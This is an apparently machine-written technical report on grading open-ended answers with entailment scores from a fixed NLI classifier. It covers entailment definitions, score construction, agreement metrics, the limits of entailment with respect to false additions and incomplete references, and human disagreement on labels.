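# Grading open-ended answers with entailment scores from a fixed model: agreement with human judgement, errors and calibration

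## How an entailment model grades an answer

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise), taken as true, entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained these labels to crowd workers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", because anyone who accepts the caption should also accept this. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true of the same photo, and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", which cannot be true of it.

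A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that estimates a probability for each label, one of which is "entailment". Researchers use such models to grade free-text answers when paying people to read every answer would cost too much. The model compares each answer with a reference answer, which is an answer or list of statements that people wrote or approved. The grade, called the entailment score, is the probability from 0 to 1 that the model gives to "entailment". Matching words is simpler but can miss correct answers written in ordinary prose. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The reference answer is "yes". A language model correctly replied that both men were American and shared a nationality, but its reply didn't contain the word "yes".

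In formal semantics, a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible circumstance in which the text is true. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) uses a looser, practical test, under which a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. For example, one text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as true. They could assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not specialised facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for Overture. They marked a pair as false if any part of the hypothesis went beyond what the text supported. An entailment score therefore estimates what an ordinary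 reader would conclude from the text and does not prove that the hypothesis follows.

### Where the models came from

Dagan and colleagues wrote their definition for a 2005 research competition with 800 test pairs, drawn mostly from news. Some pairs began as a question and a candidate answer, which annotators turned into a statement. NIST, the US standards institute, ran a later round, and its guidelines, *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), still call the definition standard. Harabagiu and Hickl (2006), in *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, used an entailment system to check answers. When asked what Peter Minuit bought for $24, their question-answering system had put a passage that never names Manhattan in first place. The entailment check discarded it and promoted a passage from sixth place that does name Manhattan. On questions whose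 expected type of answer the system could identify, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 44.1% with this kind of filtering, and to 52.4% when the system instead used entailment to rank the source passages. These early systems had little human-labelled data to learn from. Bowman and colleagues later collected 570,152 crowd-written pairs, all based on image captions, and Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, added MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Most of the NLI models in this report were trained on one or both datasets.

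People do not agree perfectly on these labels. In the 2005 challenge, two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of pairs, and the organisers discarded about a third of the original pairs as disputed or doubtful. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels per pair for a tenth of their data. All five matched for 58% of these pairs, and an individual label matched the majority 89% of the time. Agreement was weakest on "neutral", which matters for grading because the choice between entailment and neutral often decides whether an answer passes. The model card for one widely used open classifier, Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, reports 90% accuracy on MultiNLI, about the rate at which a single annotator on that dataset matches the majority.

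### From question and answer to a score

Suppose the question is "Who painted The Scream?", the reference answer is "Edvard Munch", and the answer being graded is "The Norwegian artist Edvard Munch, in 1893". Both answers are fragments, which cannot be true or false, so the researcher first joins each one to the question to make a sentence. The results are "Edvard Munch painted The Scream" and "The Norwegian artist Edvard Munch painted The Scream in 1893".

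Automating this step is harder than it looks. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tried hand-written rules and a neural network trained on human rewrites. To combine "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with "Trader Joe's", a program has to attach "where" to "go" rather than "buy", then choose a preposition. The rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", where the network correctly used "on". The network's sentences matched a human rewrite word for word 45–57% of the time, depending on the dataset. This match rate probably understates their quality, since most questions allow several good rewrites.

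Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained a larger network on the same rewrites and used it to check answers against source passages. They examined 300 errors by hand and traced only 7 to the conversion of the question. In one conversion error, the question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?", the proposed answer was "Mike Pence", and the converter returned "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". A premise about the vice president could easily entail that sentence, which does not give his age. The answers in this study were short phrases copied from a passage, so the low error count may not carry over to paragraph-long answers.

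The question and answer can also be given to the model without rewriting. In Balamurali and Cheng's template, the premise is the word "question" and the question, followed by the word "answer" and the answer being graded. The hypothesis repeats the question, followed by "ground truth" and the reference answer, and a separator marker divides the premise from the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues got worse results when they simply attached the answer to the original question, but their classifier was trained on MultiNLI alone, while Balamurali and Cheng's was trained on 33 datasets. Keeping the question in both texts helps establish what they are about. This matters because, as Bowman and colleagues point out, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same boat, and the pair is neutral otherwise.

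The entailment test can run in either direction. In the answer-to-reference direction, the graded answer is the premise and the reference is the hypothesis. The longer sentence about Munch entails the shorter one, so the answer passes, as it generally would even if the added details were false. In the reference-to-answer direction the roles are reversed, and the same answer probably fails, because "Edvard Munch painted The Scream" does not establish that he was Norwegian or that the year was 1893. True details that the reference lacks therefore tend to lower the score in this direction.

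The classifier then processes the two texts together and returns three numbers, one per label, which can be positive or negative. Suppose they are 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. (These numbers are for illustration; a good model would be more confident about Munch.) A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing by the sum of the results:

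- e^2.0 ≈ 7.39, e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and e^−1.0 ≈ 0.37, which add up to about 9.41
- entailment: 7.39 / 9.41 ≈ 0.79
- neutral: 1.65 / 9.41 ≈ 0.18
- contradiction: 0.37 / 9.41 ≈ 0.04

(The figures add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The entailment score is 0.79. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the outputs, so adding 10 to all three outputs would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Some studies combine more of these numbers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) averages the entailment probabilities from the two directions, then multiplies the average by (1 − contradiction) and by (1 − neutral), both taken from the answer-to-reference direction. The two extra factors mostly count entailment a second time, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and the factors' product therefore equals the entailment probability plus contradiction times neutral, which is usually small. If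 both directions give 0.79, the combined score is about 0.62, close to 0.79 squared. This scale is stricter, so a threshold chosen for plain entailment scores would not suit it.

A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Balamurali and Cheng count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.5. That value is a convention more than a finding, and another may fit a sample of human labels better. Chen and colleagues, in one of their tests, accept an answer if entailment is the most probable label. The two rules can give different verdicts. If entailment has a probability of 0.45 and the other two labels have 0.35 and 0.20, the second rule accepts the answer and the first rejects it. Under both rules, neutral has to count as a rejection along with contradiction because, as Demszky and colleagues note, a wrong answer need not contradict the right one. If the right answer is "Liz called Taylor",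 then "Tom called Taylor" is wrong but doesn't contradict it, since both could have called.

Finally, the researcher averages either the verdicts or the raw scores over all questions. Averaging the verdicts gives the share of answers accepted. Studies report both kinds of average, but they are not interchangeable. For example, three answers that score 0.79, 0.55 and 0.10 give an accuracy of 67% at a threshold of 0.5, but a mean score of 0.48.

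### Grading against a list of statements

A long reference answer makes a poor hypothesis because one missing detail is enough to break entailment and fail the whole answer. Graders therefore usually test short statements one at a time. For the question "Why does the Moon have phases?", the statements might be that the Moon orbits the Earth, that the Sun lights half of the Moon at any moment, and that the portion of the lit half we can see changes over the month. Each statement becomes a hypothesis, with the graded answer as the premise. If the scores are 0.97, 0.30 and 0.93, the answer covers two of the three statements at a threshold of 0.5 and gets a grade of 0.67.

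The idea goes back at least to NIST's *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines*. Its hypotheses came from clause-sized units of human-written summaries, and for each hypothesis, systems had to find every sentence in ten news articles that entailed it. Today people may write the list of statements themselves, or a program may split a long text into statements, which is called claim decomposition. Splitting the graded answer instead of the reference gives a reference-to-answer test, in which the reference must support each claim in the answer.

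Long premises remain a problem even when the hypotheses are short. The premises in MultiNLI average 22 words, so an answer of several paragraphs is much longer than the premises most classifiers were trained on. Chen and colleagues shortened long source passages by picking out the sentence that contained the answer and rewriting it to stand alone, so that "The series" became "The series The Good Place". This generally helped their MultiNLI-trained model, though the full passage worked better on two of five datasets.

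### What "fixed" means, and why people want it

A fixed evaluator is a grading model whose weights, input format and threshold stay the same for every answer and every system graded. Even with frozen weights, the scores change if the template or direction changes, or if someone misreads the output. The three outputs of the open classifier *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* are entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order, while those of Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large* are contradiction, entailment and neutral. If the numbers in the worked example had come from the second classifier, 0.79 would be the probability of contradiction and the entailment score would be 0.18.

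Entailment models are appealing partly because they are cheap and fast to run. According to *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023), its models run efficiently on cheap graphics processors and can also run on a laptop's ordinary processor. The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade the answer. Balamurali and Cheng compare their classifier with GPT-4o as a judge and estimate that the classifier is several orders of magnitude smaller, assuming GPT-4o uses about 200 billion parameters at a time. Parameter counts are only a rough proxy for cost, and Balamurali and Cheng did not compare bills or running times.

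The other attraction of an open classifier is that its scores are repeatable. Anyone can download and keep the weights, and obtain the same score for the same pair years later, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A language model behind a commercial interface is not guaranteed to give the same score later, even if the prompt asks only for an entailment label. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 hosted models mark student essays and found that several vendors' model names were aliases, which the vendor can switch to a different version. All five of the version changes he examined shifted the marks, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and one model became unavailable during the study. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which followed GPT models on a single prediction task for 18 months, reports a sharp shift in error within one day, after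 a change to the endpoint.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) isolated the effect of the weights by scoring the same machine-learning research proposals with successive versions of three open models, using the same prompt. One update made the judge more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. After another, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of those in the top 30% were replaced. Rewording the prompt restored some of the lost spread in scores, which is a good reason to treat the input format as part of the grading instrument.

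None of this evidence concerns NLI classifiers, so it does not show that they grade better. Zhang and Yang pinned each of their open models to an exact revision, so an LLM judge can also be a fixed evaluator if someone is willing to host it. A fixed evaluator that misgrades a certain kind of answer will do so every time.

### How studies measure agreement with people

Researchers test an evaluator by having people label a sample of the answers it graded, then comparing their labels with its grades. The table below gives invented counts for 100 answers.

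| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| **Evaluator rejects** | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, which here is (63 + 21) / 100, or 84%. It is easy to understand, but it can be inflated. An evaluator that accepted every answer would score 70% here, because people accepted 70 of the 100 answers.

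Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of mistake separately. Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted answers that the evaluator accepts, 63 / 70 or 90%. Specificity is the share of human-rejected answers that it rejects, 21 / 30 or 70%. This evaluator accepts too many wrong answers, but the problem does not show up in its accuracy or its average. It accepts 72% of answers and people accept 70%, because its 9 wrong acceptances nearly cancel its 7 wrong rejections.

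F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of the evaluator's acceptances that people endorse (63 / 72, or 87.5%). Here F1 is about 0.89. It ignores the 21 correct rejections, so lenient evaluators score misleadingly well when most answers are right. The evaluator that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.82. F1 also depends on which verdict counts as the positive class, and is only 0.72 for rejections in the table.

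Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the evaluator and the people judged independently, at the rates in the table, they would both accept 0.72 × 0.70 of the answers and both reject 0.28 × 0.30, so they would agree on 58.8% by chance. They actually agree on 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or 0.61.

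The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts, and it runs from −1 to 1. It uses all four cells. The numerator is the product of the two agreement counts (63 × 21) minus the product of the two error counts (9 × 7), and the denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here the MCC is also 0.61. A grader that accepts every answer has a kappa of 0 and, by convention, an MCC of 0.

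Accuracy and MCC are both hard to interpret when nearly all the answers are right. Balamurali and Cheng had several people label the same answers, and in some batches of 120, two annotators agreed 99.2% of the time but had an MCC of 0. They disagreed on only one answer in each of these batches, and the MCC is 0 if one of them accepted every answer, because verdicts that never vary cannot correlate with anything. Accuracy is more informative for such batches, provided the reader also knows how many answers were wrong.

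Unlike these measures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that people accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen answer that they rejected. If two accepted answers score 0.79 and 0.40, and two rejected ones score 0.55 and 0.10, the accepted answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Computing the AUROC requires the scores, and the table contains only the verdicts. An evaluator with an AUROC of 1 can still fail every answer at a threshold of 0.5 if all its scores are below 0.5.

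## What entailment can and cannot say about correctness

Some grading errors happen because the NLI model misclassifies a pair of texts. Others would remain even if the model classified every pair correctly, because entailment is a relation between an answer and a reference, whereas correctness also depends on the question and the facts. We can find these errors by assuming a perfect model and looking for verdicts that are still wrong.

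### Five answers to one question

The table grades five answers to the question "Which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics?" The reference answer, "Barcelona", becomes the sentence "Barcelona hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics", and entailment is checked in both directions between that sentence and each answer. The table uses the practical definition of entailment from Dagan and colleagues, which lets a reader draw on common knowledge.

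| Answer | Does the answer entail the reference? | Does the reference entail the answer? | Is the whole answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "The 1992 Summer Games took place in Barcelona" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True detail: "Barcelona hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics, which opened on 25 July" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vague answer: "A city in Spain hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics" | No | Yes | Yes |
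| False addition: "Barcelona hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics, which opened on 5 September" | Yes | No | No |
| Two cities: "Barcelona and Madrid hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics" | Yes | No | No |

The answer with the true opening date and the answer with the false one get the same verdicts in both directions. The contradiction label doesn't separate them either, because the reference contains no date and so neither entails nor contradicts either answer. So no rule that only compares the answer with this reference can accept one and reject the other.

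The contradiction label may help with "Barcelona and Madrid", because a reader who assumes that only one city hosts the Games would probably decide that the reference contradicts that answer. The verdict in the table also depends on the word "and". The reference entails "Barcelona or Madrid", which is true whenever Barcelona hosted the Games, but "Barcelona or Madrid" does not entail the reference. A system that hedges between two cities therefore passes the reference-to-answer test.

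### Additions cost nothing in the answer-to-reference direction

The answer with the false date passes because entailment, as formally defined, requires the hypothesis to be true in every circumstance where the premise is. Adding a sentence to the premise can rule out some of those circumstances but cannot add new ones, so the hypothesis is still true in all that remain. Added text therefore never removes an entailment, and testing whether the answer entails the reference cannot penalise false additions.

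Adding text to an answer can also raise its grade, since the new text may happen to entail a reference statement that the answer had missed. When the reference is a list of statements, text unrelated to any of them does not affect the score. In strict logic, even an answer that contradicts itself passes, because it can never be true and so entails every reference.

In everyday inference, new information can weaken or overturn a conclusion. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) study this as defeasible inference in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*. From "X is a bird" most people infer that X flies, until they learn that X is a penguin. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table, who are less likely to be in a work meeting if they are toddlers. Under the practical definition, then, an addition can sometimes lower the score. "Barcelona hosted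 the 1992 Summer Olympics, according to a website that later proved to be a hoax" might well fail. But the addition has to bear on the reference statement, and a wrong opening date gives a reader no reason to doubt that Barcelona was the host.

Unsupported material is common in real answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 systems on 301 factual questions. One was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, which tended to give long answers when it had no examples to follow. People rejected 86 of these answers, and 47 of the 86 contained material that the researchers could not trace to a source. BEM, a small classifier trained to compare answers with references, accepted 18 of the 47. InstructGPT, used as a judge, accepted 30, and GPT-4 accepted 9. All three graders compared the answer with a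 reference, though none is an NLI model. GPT-4 may have done better because it could also use information about the subject from its training, which a pure entailment test leaves out.

### The opposite direction, and both together

The reference entails an answer only if it supports every detail the answer adds. Testing in this direction therefore rejects the answer with the false opening date, but it also rejects the one with the true date.

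Removing information from the answer can only help it pass this test, so the safest answer is the least informative one. "A city in Spain", "a city in Europe" and "a city" all follow from the reference, but each is less useful than the one before.

A longer reference solves part of the problem. An encyclopaedia article about the Games would entail the true date and contradict the false one. But it would still entail "a city in Spain", and few answers would entail the whole article, so the researcher would need a separate short reference to check that the answer names the city.

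Requiring entailment in both directions accepts only paraphrases of the reference. This can work for answers of a few words but is too strict for long ones. Suppose an answer contains ten true details, and each has a 90% chance of appearing in the reference, independently of the others. The reference then covers all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10), so about two in three correct answers fail. A reference of one or two sentences would cover far fewer details.

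Averaging the two directions is more lenient, but with a perfect model it gives 1 to the paraphrase and 0.5 to all four other answers in the table. A threshold below 0.5 accepts all four, and a higher one rejects all four, including the answer with the true date. Unequal weights would separate the vague answer from the others, but not the true date from the false one. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) puts valid and invalid additions in separate classes of an eight-class scheme, but a grader needs facts that a short reference lacks to tell them apart.

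### Incomplete, outdated and wrong references

So far we have assumed that the reference is correct and names the only right answer, but many questions have several. For example, the benchmark that Kamalloo and colleagues used lists "Peking" as a former name of Beijing but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. Neither "Beijing was previously known as Jicheng" nor "Beijing was previously known as Peking" entails the other, since a city can have had several names. A perfect entailment model would therefore return "neutral" in both directions, as it would for many wrong answers.

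Kamalloo and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much this matters. People accepted 493 answers that did not match any reference word for word, and the researchers sorted these by cause:

- 50.3% meant the same as the reference in different words.
- 15.0% were more or less precise than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960".
- 20.6% answered questions with a list of valid answers, such as an example of a government monopoly in the United States, where the references did not include the US Postal Service.
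- 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references.

A perfect entailment model could recover most of the correct answers that differ from the reference in wording, and most of those that differ in precision if entailment in either direction counts. It could do little about the last two groups, which make up about a third of the total. That share is probably a slight overestimate, because the list group includes some answers that merely rephrase the reference. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) had earlier reported a similar pattern. Among answers that people judged definitely correct but that were missing from the reference list, 60% had the same meaning as a reference, and most of the others came from questions with several possible answers.

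References for list questions can also make grading too lenient. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) describes questions such as "All states in north-east USA" for which each reference names a single state. If the grader accepts a match with any one reference, an answer that names only Vermont passes the entailment test in both directions, although it leaves out most of the list.

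A wrong reference answer can cause wrong grades even when the entailment model makes no mistakes. Kamalloo and colleagues found a reference that gives the largest ethnic group in Mexico as "K'iche", when the correct answer is "Mestizos". A perfect model would accept "K'iche" and reject "Mestizos", so improving the model would make these grading errors more consistent.

Reference answers that were correct when written can go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, so the current answer, India, counts as wrong. By July 2025, 24–64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also tested eight language models, which gave the current answer but disagreed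 with the reference on 8–24% of the time-sensitive questions. These rates are approximate because an automated search supplied the current answers, and human reviewers found it right about 90% of the time.

Researchers can repair the references by hand. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) reports both kinds of fault in one dataset: reference answers that the evidence did not fully support, and correct model answers that the references lacked. The researchers pooled the original references with the answers from every system they tested, then labelled each answer a match, not a match or debatable. This repair covers only the answers in the pool, so the references become incomplete again if a new system produces a correct answer that nobody has reviewed.

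### What people mean by an acceptable answer

If entailment in one direction is too lenient and entailment in both is too strict, what should a grader aim for? Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define a criterion they call answer equivalence. An answer is good enough to replace the reference if it meets two conditions, judged in light of the question and its context:

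- It contains at least the relevant information in the reference and leaves none of it out.
- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

Despite the name, the relation is not symmetric, because an answer may improve on the reference. One question asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, and the reference was "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted the more complete answer "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". If the two answers were swapped, the shorter one would presumably fail for leaving out the medication.

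The condition about leaving nothing out is close to answer-to-reference entailment, though it covers only relevant information. The condition about additions has no counterpart in entailment. To apply it, a rater has to know whether the added material is true and decide whether it is too much. A rater applying the criterion to the Olympic answers would accept the paraphrase and (presumably) the true date, and reject the vague answer, the false date and the two cities. The criterion therefore distinguishes the true opening date from the false one, which entailment cannot do.

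Whether two answers match can also depend on context, though less often. When asked who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, a system answered "Queen Bees", while the reference answer was "women". Only a reader who has seen the source passage would know that these match, because the passage uses "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for women. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 examples and found that only 2–3% required reading the passage this closely. The date of grading can also matter. In their example, "4 months ago" and "February 2022" are equivalent answers to a question about the last Olympics only if they are graded in June 2022.

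People can apply the criterion consistently, at least to short answers. Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings, and where several people rated the same example, two randomly chosen ratings agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84. But the raters could see the Wikipedia passage each answer came from, and the answers were short phrases that systems had copied from it, which left little room for invented detail. The researchers also trained a classifier, BEM, on these ratings. When they tried it on answers that a model had written itself, it generally accepted extra details even when the passage didn't support them.

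Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, sort answers into four groups based on entailment verdicts from GPT-3.5. They apply this scheme to two sets of answers that people had already graded, one to questions from the Natural Questions benchmark and the other to questions from TriviaQA.

| Group | Entailment pattern | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
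|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Only the answer entails the reference | 514 | 168 |
| Equivalent | Each entails the other | 10,061 | 7,890 |
| Inferior | Only the reference entails the answer | 1,000 | 460 |
| Incorrect | Neither entails the other | 3,470 | 1,172 |

Yao and Barbosa count the first three groups as correct. A perfect model using this rule would accept all five Olympic answers, including the false date and the two cities. The rule still agrees with human verdicts fairly well on these datasets, probably because most answers are short and fall into the equivalent group. Entailment runs in only one direction for 10.1% of the Natural Questions answers and 6.5% of the TriviaQA answers.

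Yao and Barbosa also tested whether people prefer the groups in the order shown. The label "superior" implies that extra information makes an answer better. On Natural Questions, the odds that people accepted a superior answer were 1.35 times the odds for an equivalent one, but on TriviaQA they were 0.17 times the odds. The TriviaQA group is small and the test does not identify the cause, but extra information that was false would produce this result.

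Graders accept inferior answers because the questions are often vague. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, a system answered "the small intestine". The reference answer was "in the duodenum", which is the first part of the small intestine. The human grader accepted the system's answer, in line with guidelines that allow any level of detail when the question does not specify one. Under answer equivalence, a rater could reject the same answer for leaving out relevant information. Neither verdict is a mistake, so "agreement with human judgement" means agreement with people who followed particular instructions. An evaluator that agrees well with one group of raters may agree less with another.

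### People also disagree about entailment itself

The table of Olympic answers is based on the assumption that each pair of texts has one right label. Disagreement between annotators does not by itself refute this, since some of them may be careless. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether carelessness could fully explain the disagreement. They drew sentence pairs from five NLI datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale for how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

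If a pair had one true answer and raters differed only through noise, its ratings should form a single cluster. The researchers fitted one model with a single cluster and another that could use several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. A single cluster was enough for most pairs, but for 20% a second cluster carried more than a fifth of the weight, and models with extra clusters generally predicted the held-back ratings better. More ratings would not settle such cases, as when raters split over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

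Giving people more context did not reduce their disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people a pair of single words, a pair of sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Some of the increase could be because longer texts are harder to read, and the evidence for separate clusters of ratings grew from words to sentences but not significantly from sentences to paragraphs. The results are therefore only weak evidence that people disagree more about paragraph-long answers than about short ones, but they give no reason to expect less disagreement.

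Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each example in their dataset, ChaosNLI, for a total of 464,500. The dataset includes 3,113 pairs from MultiNLI and from the caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues, all chosen because only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new labels changed the majority for 25% of the caption pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral". Another pair, about whether a person gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety", split the new annotators 50–50 between entailment and neutral. The changed labels make up only 4–5% of the full development sets,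 so most NLI labels are not in doubt.

Nie and colleagues tested classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa and found that they did worst where people disagreed. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. The models' probabilities also did not reflect how people's labels were split. The researchers measured the gap between the two on a scale where 0 means identical. On the MultiNLI pairs, a second panel of 100 people came within 0.07 of the first, while every model was at least 0.30 away. Giving each label a probability of one third would have done about as well as the models. An entailment score of 0.6 from such a model therefore does not mean that 60% of people would choose "entailment".

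Even an accurate score of 60% could arise in different ways. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes cases where everyone shares the same uncertain judgement from cases where different people hold different definite readings. If a question is ambiguous, some raters may be sure that the answer is right and others sure that it is wrong. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that NLI systems should identify such ambiguities rather than only predict how the votes will split. This would help with grading, because rewording the question can fix an ambiguity but may not help when everyone finds the inference uncertain.

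### Label probability, acceptance and truth

A grader's output can therefore estimate three different quantities:

- the probability of the label "entailment" for a pair of texts,
- the probability that a rater accepts the answer,
- whether the answer is true.

An entailment model estimates only the label probability, which can differ greatly from the probability that an answer is true or that a rater would accept it. The benchmark with the outdated population question is an example. If a system answers "China" and the reference is "China", the entailment score should be close to 1, although the answer is now false. Whether raters accept it depends on what they can see. The raters in Bulian and colleagues' study saw the reference and a source passage, so many would probably accept "China". The annotators in Kamalloo and colleagues' study saw only the question and the answer but could use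 a search engine, so they would have a good chance of catching the error. Raters can also reject a true answer, as they would "a city in Spain" under answer equivalence.

A simple formula connects the label probability to acceptance. Let *s* be the entailment score, and suppose that it is an accurate label probability. Let *a* be the share of entailing answers that raters accept and *b* the share of non-entailing answers that they accept, and assume that these shares are the same at every score. The probability that a rater accepts the answer is then

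*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose raters accept 95% of entailing answers. If the references are incomplete, raters may also accept 30% of non-entailing answers, and an answer that scores 0.1 then has a 37% chance of acceptance (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.30). With more complete references, the second share might fall to 5%, and an answer with the same score would have a 14% chance. These shares are invented. The real ones depend on the questions, the references and the instructions to raters, so they have to come from human labels for the specific task.

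## Agreement with human raters on short factual answers

Short factual answers should suit an entailment grader, because the reference is a word, a phrase or a sentence, and most answers either paraphrase it or are plainly different. In the studies below, small NLI models agree with human verdicts on about 82–89% of such answers. But searching the answer for the exact words of the reference sometimes agrees nearly as often, and a second person agrees much more often.

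### Student answers and source passages

Researchers used entailment to grade students' answers before they used it to grade those of language models. In *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) ran a competition in which programs marked students' answers to science questions. The answers came from students using a tutoring program about electricity and from school science assessments. They averaged 10 and 13 words respectively, according to Haller, Aldea and colleagues (2022) in *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning*.

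The premise was the question plus the student's answer, and the hypothesis was the reference answer. The premise had to include the question because students leave out information that is already in it. Asked how to tell which of two minerals is harder, one student wrote "The harder will leave a scratch on the other", without mentioning minerals.

Before the competition, the organisers labelled a sample of answers for entailment and compared the labels with the existing marks. Every answer with a mark other than "correct" failed the entailment test. Some "correct" answers failed it too, because the markers had given students credit for knowledge they hadn't written down. Even a perfect entailment model would therefore have been somewhat too strict on this sample. The organisers had also removed questions with several unrelated correct answers, which made the task easier for entailment.

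The organisers scored each program by averaging its F1 on correct answers and its F1 on incorrect answers. Across five test sets, the best of nine entries scored 0.720, and a simple word-overlap baseline scored 0.682. Only four entries beat the baseline, and none did on new questions about electricity. These programs predate modern NLI models and most relied on text similarity, so their scores are a poor guide to how current classifiers perform. The strength of the baseline is more relevant, since later studies also found simple baselines hard to beat.

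A pilot task split each reference answer into small pieces, such as the link between "contains" and "seeds" in a rule for recognising fruit. Programs had to classify each piece as expressed or missing in the student's answer. Only one team took part. Its best run scored 0.73–0.80, compared with about 0.4 for a baseline that marked every piece as missing.

Chen and colleagues checked answers against source passages with a much stronger classifier. They first tried it on SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the passage. A question-answering system still proposed answers to these questions, and the classifier had to reject them. One question asked which naval base fell to the Normans, and the system proposed Dyrrachium. The passage says only that Dyrrachium fell again to the Byzantines, so the classifier correctly rejected the answer.

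The classifier rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the answers to answerable ones. The answers to the answerable questions were the benchmark's own annotations, which are phrases from the passage, so the 82.5% doesn't measure how often the classifier would accept a correct answer that a system had put in its own words.

A harder test was to rank answers across five datasets by how likely they were to be right. Classifiers trained only on NLI data did poorly, and Chen and colleagues concluded that they could not serve as effective verifiers by themselves. Adding training pairs made from question-answering data brought the classifier roughly level with the question-answering system's own confidence. Combining the two worked best, raising the average word-overlap F1 from 81.6 to 87.1 on the 20% of questions where confidence was highest.

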